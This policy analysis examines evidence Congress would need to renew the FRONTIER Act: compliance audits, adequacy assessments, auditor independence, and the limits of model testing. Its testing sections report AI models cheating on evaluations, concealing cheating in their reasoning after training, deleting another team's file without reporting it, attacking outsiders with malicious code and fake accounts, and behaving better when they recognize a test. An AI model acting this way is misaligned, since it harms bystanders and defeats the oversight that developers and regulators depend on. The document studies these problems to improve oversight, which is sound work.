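Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and to have a senior manager review the results before release. The company tests a model for one afternoon, the manager reads a two-page summary, and the model goes on sale. A compliance auditor would find the test results and the manager's signature, and pass the company. An adequacy assessor would ask whether an afternoon of testing could have found the danger and what result would have stopped the release, and the company could fail on both points.

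Some published frameworks would give a compliance auditor very little to check. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. An auditor who checked xAI against that document alone could pass the company without learning much about its safety.

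Even a company that publishes a lot can comply with a rule without showing that its evidence is adequate, as Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 illustrates. Anthropic assessed how far its models could automate AI research. The models had become too capable for most of its tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). A compliance auditor could record that Anthropic had made an assessment, but whether the opinions of 16 employees are strong enough evidence is a question about adequacy.

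A developer can also fail the audit even if its safeguards pass the assessment. A company with a strict, detailed framework has more promises to break, so its auditor may list a dozen departures even if its safeguards are still the best in the industry. If Congress ranked developers by their number of departures, it would reward vague promises, and developers could improve their rank by weakening their frameworks. The FRONTIER Act limits this by having the Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks. A renewal file should still include every version of each framework, so that readers can see whether a clean audit followed better conduct or lower standards.

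Adequacy is harder to judge, partly because of how the FRONTIER Act defines it. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. As with near misses, nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe with much confidence, so two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts from the same files. The verdict is therefore less useful to Congress than the weaknesses the assessors found and the repairs they recommended.

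### Deadlines and duties in the FRONTIER Act

Large frontier developers would have to hire their first compliance auditor within a year of enactment. The auditor would need technical expertise in AI safety but not a government licence. It would get access to records, staff and systems, and would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

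For very large developers, the U.S. House of Representatives bill also sets deadlines around each six-monthly adequacy report from a verification organization:

1. The organization sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organization in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommended repair.
3. Within another seven days, the organization gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
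4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the organization must report this within seven days. It must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. These provisions are needed because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as models and software change.

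The schedule would record when each weakness was found and when it was repaired. That is the best evidence an audit can offer on whether the duties change what developers do. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the company may have already known about the weakness and planned the repair. Auditors can check this by searching the company's internal list of known problems from before the audit. If the weakness isn't on it, the audit probably prompted the repair.

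The FRONTIER Act's penalties apply to developers that refuse access, miss deadlines or misstate facts, but not to those that decline a recommended repair. A developer could reply on time that it intends to do nothing, without penalty. Bullock found the same gap in the June draft. The Under Secretary could close the gap, since the bill calls for regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

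Some developers would never have an adequacy assessment. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes that a company counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research company that spends well over $10 billion before it sells anything would be exempt. King proposes making either threshold sufficient.

### Illinois's audits begin in 2028

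Illinois will probably produce the first audits of frontier AI developers required by US law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of these developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Its rules for auditors closely resemble those for compliance audits in the FRONTIER Act. The federal auditor would test compliance with the developer's framework, but the Illinois auditor must also check compliance with the section's other duties, such as publishing model reports and making no false or misleading statements about risk. Illinois doesn't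 require an adequacy assessment.

In Illinois, developers' duty to publish a framework begins on the same day as their duty to be audited. Most large developers already have frameworks because of California's law, but the first Illinois auditors may have to test some that are only weeks old. The Illinois law requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. A developer that hires its auditor on time could therefore publish its first report well into 2028, or later.

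If Congress doesn't preempt these state audits, it will have a year or more of practical experience with them before it has to decide anything about federal audits. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers outside audits, so passing the bill could end Illinois's program before the first report appears. Congress could avoid this by letting the first round of state audits finish.

### A hypothetical renewal in 2029

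Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law on January 1, 2027, with the three-year sunset from the June draft added, so that everything in it would expire on January 1, 2030. Suppose also that the renewal file was due on April 1, 2029, nine months before expiry, which is close to the lead time for renewing the FDA's user fees.

Large developers would have to hire their first compliance auditors by January 1, 2028. If an audit takes six months, each developer would have one finished report by July 2028 and a second by July 2029, but only the first would be ready in time for the file. The deadline for hiring auditors for a third round would be the day the law expired.

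Adequacy assessments would start later. The Under Secretary would have until June 30, 2027 to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verification organization. The dates in the table are based on the assumption that developers take the full year and that each first report comes six months later.

| First licence issued | Developers must hire by | First reports due | Assessments per developer on April 1, 2029 | Assessments per developer before expiry |
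|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2027 | June 30, 2028 | December 30, 2028 | 1 | 3 |
| January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 | July 1, 2029 | 0 | 1 |
| July 1, 2028 | July 1, 2029 | January 1, 2030 | 0 | 0 |

With five developers, the national file might contain five compliance audits and no adequacy assessments. Even in the fastest case, it would contain only one assessment per developer. Nobody could tell from a single round whether developers were improving or old weaknesses had come back.

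The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would have started both checks within a year of enactment but set no deadline for writing the licensing rules, so developers might have had to hire licensed organizations before any existed. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem by starting the duty after the first licence. But if the law also had a sunset, a slow or reluctant regulator could delay the first licence until the law expired. If Congress wants both features, it should also count the three years from the first licence, or require a minimum number of assessment rounds, perhaps three, before the law can expire.

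### What outside reviews have found so far

No law has yet forced a US frontier developer to accept an audit, but several have volunteered for outside reviews. The broadest, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.

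METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. Companies would have had little reason to publish such a finding about themselves, so the report is good evidence that outsiders can learn things model reports leave out.

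METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls METR's review the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. That may well be true, but METR also openly acknowledges the review's limits. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. Companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned the removals only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

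Companies could withdraw silently, so it is hard to know what the sample represents. xAI isn't among the four companies, and readers can't tell whether METR never asked it, it declined, or it dropped out. A legal duty to take part would remove that uncertainty. The FRONTIER Act also requires a verification organization to describe any material limit on its access, so Congress would know what the organization could not examine.

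Other reviews have covered one company at a time. METR lists several of Anthropic, including a March 2026 review of the company's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. That month METR also published the results of a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, which found several new weaknesses. For the review that discussed the staff survey, Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement. In each case, Anthropic had agreed to let METR examine the subject. The reviews can't be combined to estimate how common a weakness is across the industry.

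Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out significant deception by the company. The lowest level describes the best of current practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out or promote such audits, which gives them an interest in more auditing but makes their admission about current practice more credible. If every audit report stated its level, Congress could better judge how much reassurance to take from a finding of no problems.

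### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Developers would choose and pay their own auditors under both Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. Bullock expects auditors in Illinois to compete to give developers the least trouble, and thinks only the chance of a lawsuit would discourage a company from hiring one that approves everything. King expects competition to improve the work, because each auditor would build a reputation and no developer wants one that is slow or incompetent. But a developer may also prefer an auditor that finds little, so Congress would need to make thorough audits more profitable than lenient ones.

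Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested changes to auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes their two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. Some factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the rest, chosen at random, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

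Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

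The FRONTIER Act adopts little of this package. It bars developers and compliance auditors from having a financial interest in each other and bars payments that depend on the results, but an auditor can still lose next year's contract by being too strict. Verification organizations must demonstrate their independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and can lose it if they approve inadequate safeguards without identifying the problem. This gives them a reason to report weaknesses, perhaps including trivial ones. The licence matters more because the bill shields these organizations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes the deterrent that Bullock mentions.

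The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. She could use that power for random checks like those in Gujarat. If she picked one report in five, an organization that wrote four reports a year would have about a 59% chance of at least one check that year (1 − 0.8⁴). Repeating an AI assessment is less conclusive than remeasuring smoke, since two honest assessors can disagree, but it would still expose an assessor who never opened the relevant files.

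Accounting shows the limits of overseeing auditors. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. In 46% of the audits its inspectors examined in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors often pick risky audits, so the failure rate across all audits is probably lower, but two decades of inspections hadn't made careful work routine.

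Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. The FRONTIER Act instead has GAO report to Congress every year on whether the licensed organizations are independent and numerous enough. But GAO wouldn't have to test whether any particular assessment was right, and its reports wouldn't cover the unlicensed firms that do compliance audits.

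Auditors can depend on the company they audit even when it doesn't pay them. METR's investigators worked unpaid at OpenAI in the Hugging Face case and still accepted limits on what they could examine. A guaranteed right of access may protect an auditor's independence as much as a rule about fees.

### Missing standards and missing firms

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety has few settled standards. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the audit requirements "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, so some of the companies it covers apparently accept the uncertainty.

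The FRONTIER Act requires each organization that applies for a licence to submit a plan describing its methods and how it will keep them current, and it requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments. King considers this flexibility the bill's main strength, because technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. But organizations using different methods will produce findings that Congress can't easily compare when it decides on renewal. Assessors will also depend on tests of the models, and those tests have their own problems.

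Finding enough qualified assessors may take longer than writing the rules. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, Khan (2026) warns that policymakers would have to build the private assessment industry from scratch. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to assess, government assessors might be faster and more independent. King argues instead that a market would attract former AI company engineers and insurance experts whom the government might struggle to hire. Engineers who have just left a developer know where to look for problems, but any who still own its shares have a conflict of interest.

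Having few auditors would also affect the evidence. If one organization assessed every developer, its ratings would be consistent, but everyone relying on them would share its blind spots. The Under Secretary would hesitate to revoke its licence, since no other organization could take over the work.

### What Congress and the public would see

Assessment reports that reach the Under Secretary would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law. Illinois similarly exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the state. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of a developer's weaknesses would help attackers.

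The public would still get redacted versions, but the developer would decide what to remove. The FRONTIER Act lets it redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and its "risk-prevention mechanisms", among other things. Almost every finding in an adequacy assessment concerns a risk-prevention mechanism, so a company could try to black out most of the substance. The Under Secretary can review a disputed redaction and see the full report. Khan makes a related complaint about OpenAI's proposal, that an audit of compliance with a company's own framework doesn't check whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified. A law could add those checks to the audit.

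Congress can obtain documents that are exempt from public records laws, but only if someone sends them or a committee asks. The June draft would have required CAISI to publish summaries of audit findings and recommend changes in the law if it saw a pattern. The FRONTIER Act drops that duty. Its annual report to Congress covers critical safety incidents, and GAO's covers the market for assessors. Members could vote on renewal while the Commerce Department holds the audit findings and nobody is responsible for summarizing them.

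An expiry date could also lead to the loss of the underlying files. The June draft requires developers and auditors to keep reports and supporting materials for five years, but section 112, which contains that requirement, expires after three. A developer could argue that it was free to delete everything once the section expired. Congress should put the duty to keep records in a section with no end date.

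### Recording findings the same way

Congress could learn much from audits without seeing secrets if every auditor described findings in the same terms. Now, one auditor might report "weak monitoring" as a single finding while another lists six gaps. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary prescribe report formats, which could require four entries for each finding.

| Entry | What the auditor records |
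|---|---|
| Type | A missing safeguard, a safeguard that doesn't work, a departure from the framework, or an inaccurate record |
| Severity | How many other working safeguards stood between the weakness and serious harm |
| Time to repair | Days from the audit report until the auditor retested the repair and it held |
| Recurrence | Whether the same cause appeared in an earlier audit, including an audit of a previous model |

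As with near misses, a second auditor should independently rate the severity of a sample of findings. Raw agreement between the two auditors can be misleading. If both rate 80% of findings as minor and 20% as serious, they would agree on 68% of them even if they assigned the ratings at random (0.8² + 0.2²), so 70% agreement would be barely better than chance.

Average repair times can also make a developer's record look better than it is. Suppose an auditor finds ten weaknesses, and the developer repairs six in an average of 20 days but leaves four open for most of a year. Reporting an "average repair time of 20 days" would leave out the four worst cases. The share repaired within 90 days, here 60%, is less misleading, and the file should list how long each unrepaired weakness has been open.

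Auditors should also record which areas they examined without finding a problem and which they didn't examine. If a weakness is missing from a developer's second report, Congress needs to know whether the auditor tested the repair or examined other areas instead. Otherwise it can't judge whether the weakness recurred.

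## What tests of AI models can show

Evaluators can also test the models themselves by giving them tasks and recording what they do. There are three kinds of test, and people often quote a result from one as if it came from another.

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, when someone tries hard to make it do so. A behavior test measures what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. A safeguard test measures whether users can get harmful help despite the model's refusals and filters.

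| Test | What the evaluator does | Renewal question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Turns off the safeguards and tries to get the model's best performance | Does the risk persist, and does the law cover the models that pose it? |
| Behavior | Gives the model a task and watches for cheating or sabotage | Does the risk persist, and are developers training models to respect limits? |
| Safeguard | Attacks the version that customers use | Do the duties change what developers do? |

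Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both cover capabilities and safeguards in separate chapters, so a regulator could ask for results in this form without much extra work.

### Capability scores and the persistence of risk

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models that took different tests can be compared. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous high. Epoch had reported in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, a pace at which a five-point gain takes roughly four months.

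The index shows that models are becoming more capable in general. To learn whether they are becoming more dangerous, Congress would need scores on specific harmful tasks.

Neither kind of score is much evidence of whether the law works. The law requires developers to publish, report and submit to checks, but it doesn't require them to build weaker models, so capability would probably rise about as fast without it. Higher scores in 2029 would therefore not prove that the law had failed, though supporters could fairly cite them as a sign that the danger hasn't passed.

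Capability scores can also be too high or too low. They are too high if a model cheats. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asks models to hack into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried to break the rules in some runs. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. AISI now reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, which takes time that a regulator with a deadline may not have.

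The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the US institute, CAISI, found similar problems when it searched old benchmark transcripts. In some, agents had looked up information about the solution that the test's designers never meant them to have. Human reviewers confirmed each case, but NIST warned that its search tool could have missed others.

Test scores understate a model's abilities if evaluators give it too little time or poor tools, or if the model deliberately underperforms. Google's report has a section on "deliberate underperformance" in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A low capability score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, provided someone has checked the high score for cheating.

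### Gray Swan's rates for cheating and broken safeguards

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

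OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. Rates for four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The gap between the top and bottom of that list is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If a developer cut its model's cheating rate from 4% to 2% after an audit, evaluators would need about 1,100 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual 95% standard. Repeating the same 25 scenarios doesn't fully solve this, because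 a model that cheats once in a scenario is likely to cheat in it again, so the runs aren't independent.

Gray Swan's safeguard tests report the chance that a single attempt to get forbidden help will succeed. For biological weapons, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. A determined user can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 77% of the time (1 − 0.971⁵⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that stops one version of a request may stop them all. The renewal file should therefore include tests with a realistic number of tries.

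The number of agents in a test also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing one agent at a time could therefore miss most of the cheating. This applies even to agents that are meant to work alone, since the supposedly isolated agents in the Hugging Face break-in found a way to exchange messages.

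### Comparing results from different years

In spring 2025 Gray Swan and AISI ran a public contest to break the safeguards of AI agents. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The success rate was nearly a fifth lower, but that alone is not enough evidence to tell Congress that safeguards had improved by that much.

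The two figures can't support that. The contests covered different models, and the 2025 contest had its own list of 44 harmful behaviors. Attackers also had another year and a half to learn. If they became more skilled, safeguards might have improved by more than a fifth. If the second contest included more well-defended models, the average could have fallen without any developer improving its safeguards.

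Reusing old results causes problems even within one institution. NIST notes that the benchmarks in its study had different sets of models and different numbers of samples because staff had originally collected the data for other purposes. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A test can't distinguish among models once nearly all of them get full marks, and if the questions leak into training data, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent such leaks.

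Running a fixed set of tests on both old and new models would make it much easier to tell whether a change in results comes from the models or the tests. Suppose a 2027 model cheats in 8% of runs on that year's test, and a 2029 model cheats in 4% on a newer test. If the 2027 model also cheats in 4% of runs on the newer test, the apparent improvement came from the test. If it still cheats in 8%, the newer model cheats less under those conditions. Evaluators should use the same tools, time limits and grading software for both models. They should also keep part of the test set secret and check that the questions haven't become too easy.

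Evaluators should also run new tests on old models, because the tests can expose traits that nobody knew to look for. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its plans. Nobody noticed this when the model was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

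Researchers can repeat a test on the same model only while that model is still available. A commenter on *Is Gemini 3 scheming in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wanted to repeat its experiment but found that Google had already retired Gemini 3 Pro. The commenter used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead, so the new test can't show whether the original result would have held up.

### Google's 61% improvement

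Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google accidentally tested the effect of training a model on that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

According to figures Cheng quotes from Google's safety report, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Anyone monitoring those terms would have thought the training was a success. But signs of cheating in the model's actual solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

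If cheating rose in line with those signs, 1,000 cheats at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. The model had mainly learned to stop mentioning its cheating. In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the scoring system couldn't see the model's reasoning and mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and Google didn't use it in any product, so the exact percentages may not apply to commercial models.

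A renewal law could accidentally create the same pressure. If Congress judged developers by how often their models admitted to cheating, a company could improve its score by training its models not to admit it. Asking the models afterwards is no safer, because in AISI's experiments, models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Evaluators can use tests that don't depend on the model's account of itself. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The method will miss shortcuts that the designers didn't plant, but a developer can't improve the score just by training a model not to mention the shortcuts it takes.

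### When newer models recognize the test

A model may also behave better because it suspects that someone is testing it. This suspicion, called evaluation awareness, makes one of the most encouraging results of 2026 hard to interpret.

In July, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who were not involved in the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI reported no real-world harm.

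*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model received a hacking exercise with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers measured how often the models attacked an outside party, and what reasons they gave when they didn't.

| Model | Runs in which it attacked an outsider | Main reason it gave for stopping |
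|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
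| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved a great deal after Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would respect its limits) in only 2% of runs, and the newer models said so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on which explanation is right.

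Recognizing tests could greatly lower a model's measured attack rate. For example, an old model might never suspect a test and attack in 10% of runs. A new model might recognize 80% of tests and never attack in those, but attack in 10% of the rest. Its measured attack rate would be 2%, a fifth of the old model's, even though it would be no safer in situations it believed were real.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its software tools were returning fabricated results. It might have been more careful if it had thought the target was real, so its 32% may be too high. But during the July incident, Mythos 5 wrongly described its real victims as simulated. A model that attacks whenever it decides its targets are simulated is dangerous if it can't reliably tell them from real ones. AISI seems right to recommend treating bad behavior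 as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

The two zeros in the table also mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm, which is more reassuring if those were the real reasons it stopped. Congress would see the same number for both models unless the file included the reasons.

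In one test, a model's statements about right and wrong were a poor guide to its actions, so a questionnaire about its values would not have predicted them. Researchers replayed the July incident with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

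No evaluator can yet fully correct for evaluation awareness. Reporting results separately for runs in which the model voiced no suspicion would help, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The Google result suggests that if developers penalized models for mentioning tests, the models might stop mentioning them but still suspect them. A fall in bad behavior during tests is more convincing if incidents in ordinary use fall too. Bad results can count for more than good ones, since an attack during a test shows that the model will attack under at least some conditions.

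### Does 10^26 still mark the dangerous models?

Lawmakers base the threshold on training computation because it is a rough guide to capability and a developer can estimate it in advance. It becomes a worse guide as developers learn to get more capability from each operation. A developer can also improve a finished model's results by running it longer on each task, which does not add to the training computation.

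A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters (learned numbers) a model uses for each token, or word fragment, times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its developer's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the law's 10^26 threshold, yet the model performed about as well as leading closed models of its day on many benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 is now badly out of date, but if developers could halve the computation needed for a given capability each year, matching a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027 would take only 5 × 10^25 in 2029, and the law would not cover the newer model.

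Current open-weight models make the question more urgent. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. It had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous version had scored 33%. Safeguard tests are of little use for judging such a model, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

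The hacking score doesn't show whether the threshold covers Kimi K3.1 Pro. A regulator would need a figure for the model's training computation to determine that, and even then a US law may be hard to enforce against a company in China. A better test of the threshold would run the same dangerous-capability tasks on models above and below it. Suppose evaluators test 12 models above the threshold and 18 below, and find that ten of those above and three of those below can do serious harm. The threshold then covers ten of the 13 dangerous models and burdens two harmless ones. No one appears to have published such a comparison for the 10^26 threshold, so the available tests can't yet show how well it separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

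Supporters of a high threshold could reply that the law is meant to catch new dangers where they first appear, in the largest models, and that defenders will have had time to prepare by the time smaller models can do the same things. This argument is reasonable when applied to hacking, where companies can fix known flaws. It is less reasonable for biological weapons, where a two-year delay doesn't by itself make an ability harmless.

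King proposes letting the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, and covering any model that scores high enough on designated benchmarks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the metric as well as change the number. A benchmark trigger would cover capable models trained with less compute, but a developer wouldn't know until after training whether the law applied, and would have a reason to keep scores low. Using both triggers would reduce the effect of low scores, since a model trained with enough compute would be covered regardless of how it scored.

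### Who should run the tests and keep the results

Developers know their models best and can test them earliest, but they also choose which results to publish. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Government institutes don't have developers as customers. They can also draw on classified intelligence and weapons experts, as Khan notes, but they currently have no guaranteed access to the models and too little of the developers' expertise.

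Developers can withhold voluntary access before a release, when testers need it. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI included the model in its October study, but those results came after the release. In the United States, a June executive order set up voluntary testing before release, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about it.

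CAISI would be the best choice to run a small core of tests on every covered model, with licensed private assessors free to add their own. Khan points out a weakness in OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, which is that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI should still finish late tests, because a late test is much better than none for the renewal record. Khan also notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development. The renewal record should list these as gaps rather than fill them with whatever benchmarks exist.

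Evaluators need two versions of each model, one with safeguards off for capability tests and the one customers get. They also need the model's full written reasoning. AISI lacked that for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in its July work on cheating, so it had to leave them out of part of the analysis. Outside researchers who find flaws without a developer's permission also need legal protection, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

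CAISI should choose the core tests before the duties begin, run them on the models available then, and repeat the whole set each year. For the hypothetical renewal in 2029, the last round would have to finish by early that year for its results to be included in the file on April 1.

To let others check the results, the archive should hold more than scores. For every test, it should include the questions, the grading software, the exact model version, the time and tools allowed, and the full transcripts, including those of failed and abandoned runs. It should also record whether safeguards were on and how often the model appeared to treat the task as a possible test. Much of this would have to stay confidential, because leaked questions would spoil the tests.

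The models themselves are harder to store. A government archive of frontier weights would be an obvious target for thieves, so it would be safer to require each developer to keep its old models in working order and run them for CAISI on request. That requirement should last until at least a year after the renewal vote, so that if a senator doubts that models have become safer since 2027, someone can still run the same test on the old and new models.

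## What the rules cost

Rules for frontier developers can require them to pay staff to write frameworks and reports, and to pay outsiders to audit them. Developers may also have to release models later, or show trade secrets to auditors and officials. Smaller firms may find it harder to compete, and governments have to pay people to read what developers send. Salaries and audit fees are the easiest to estimate because they appear in company accounts, but the losses from delay and weaker competition could be far larger.

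### Counting only what the rule adds

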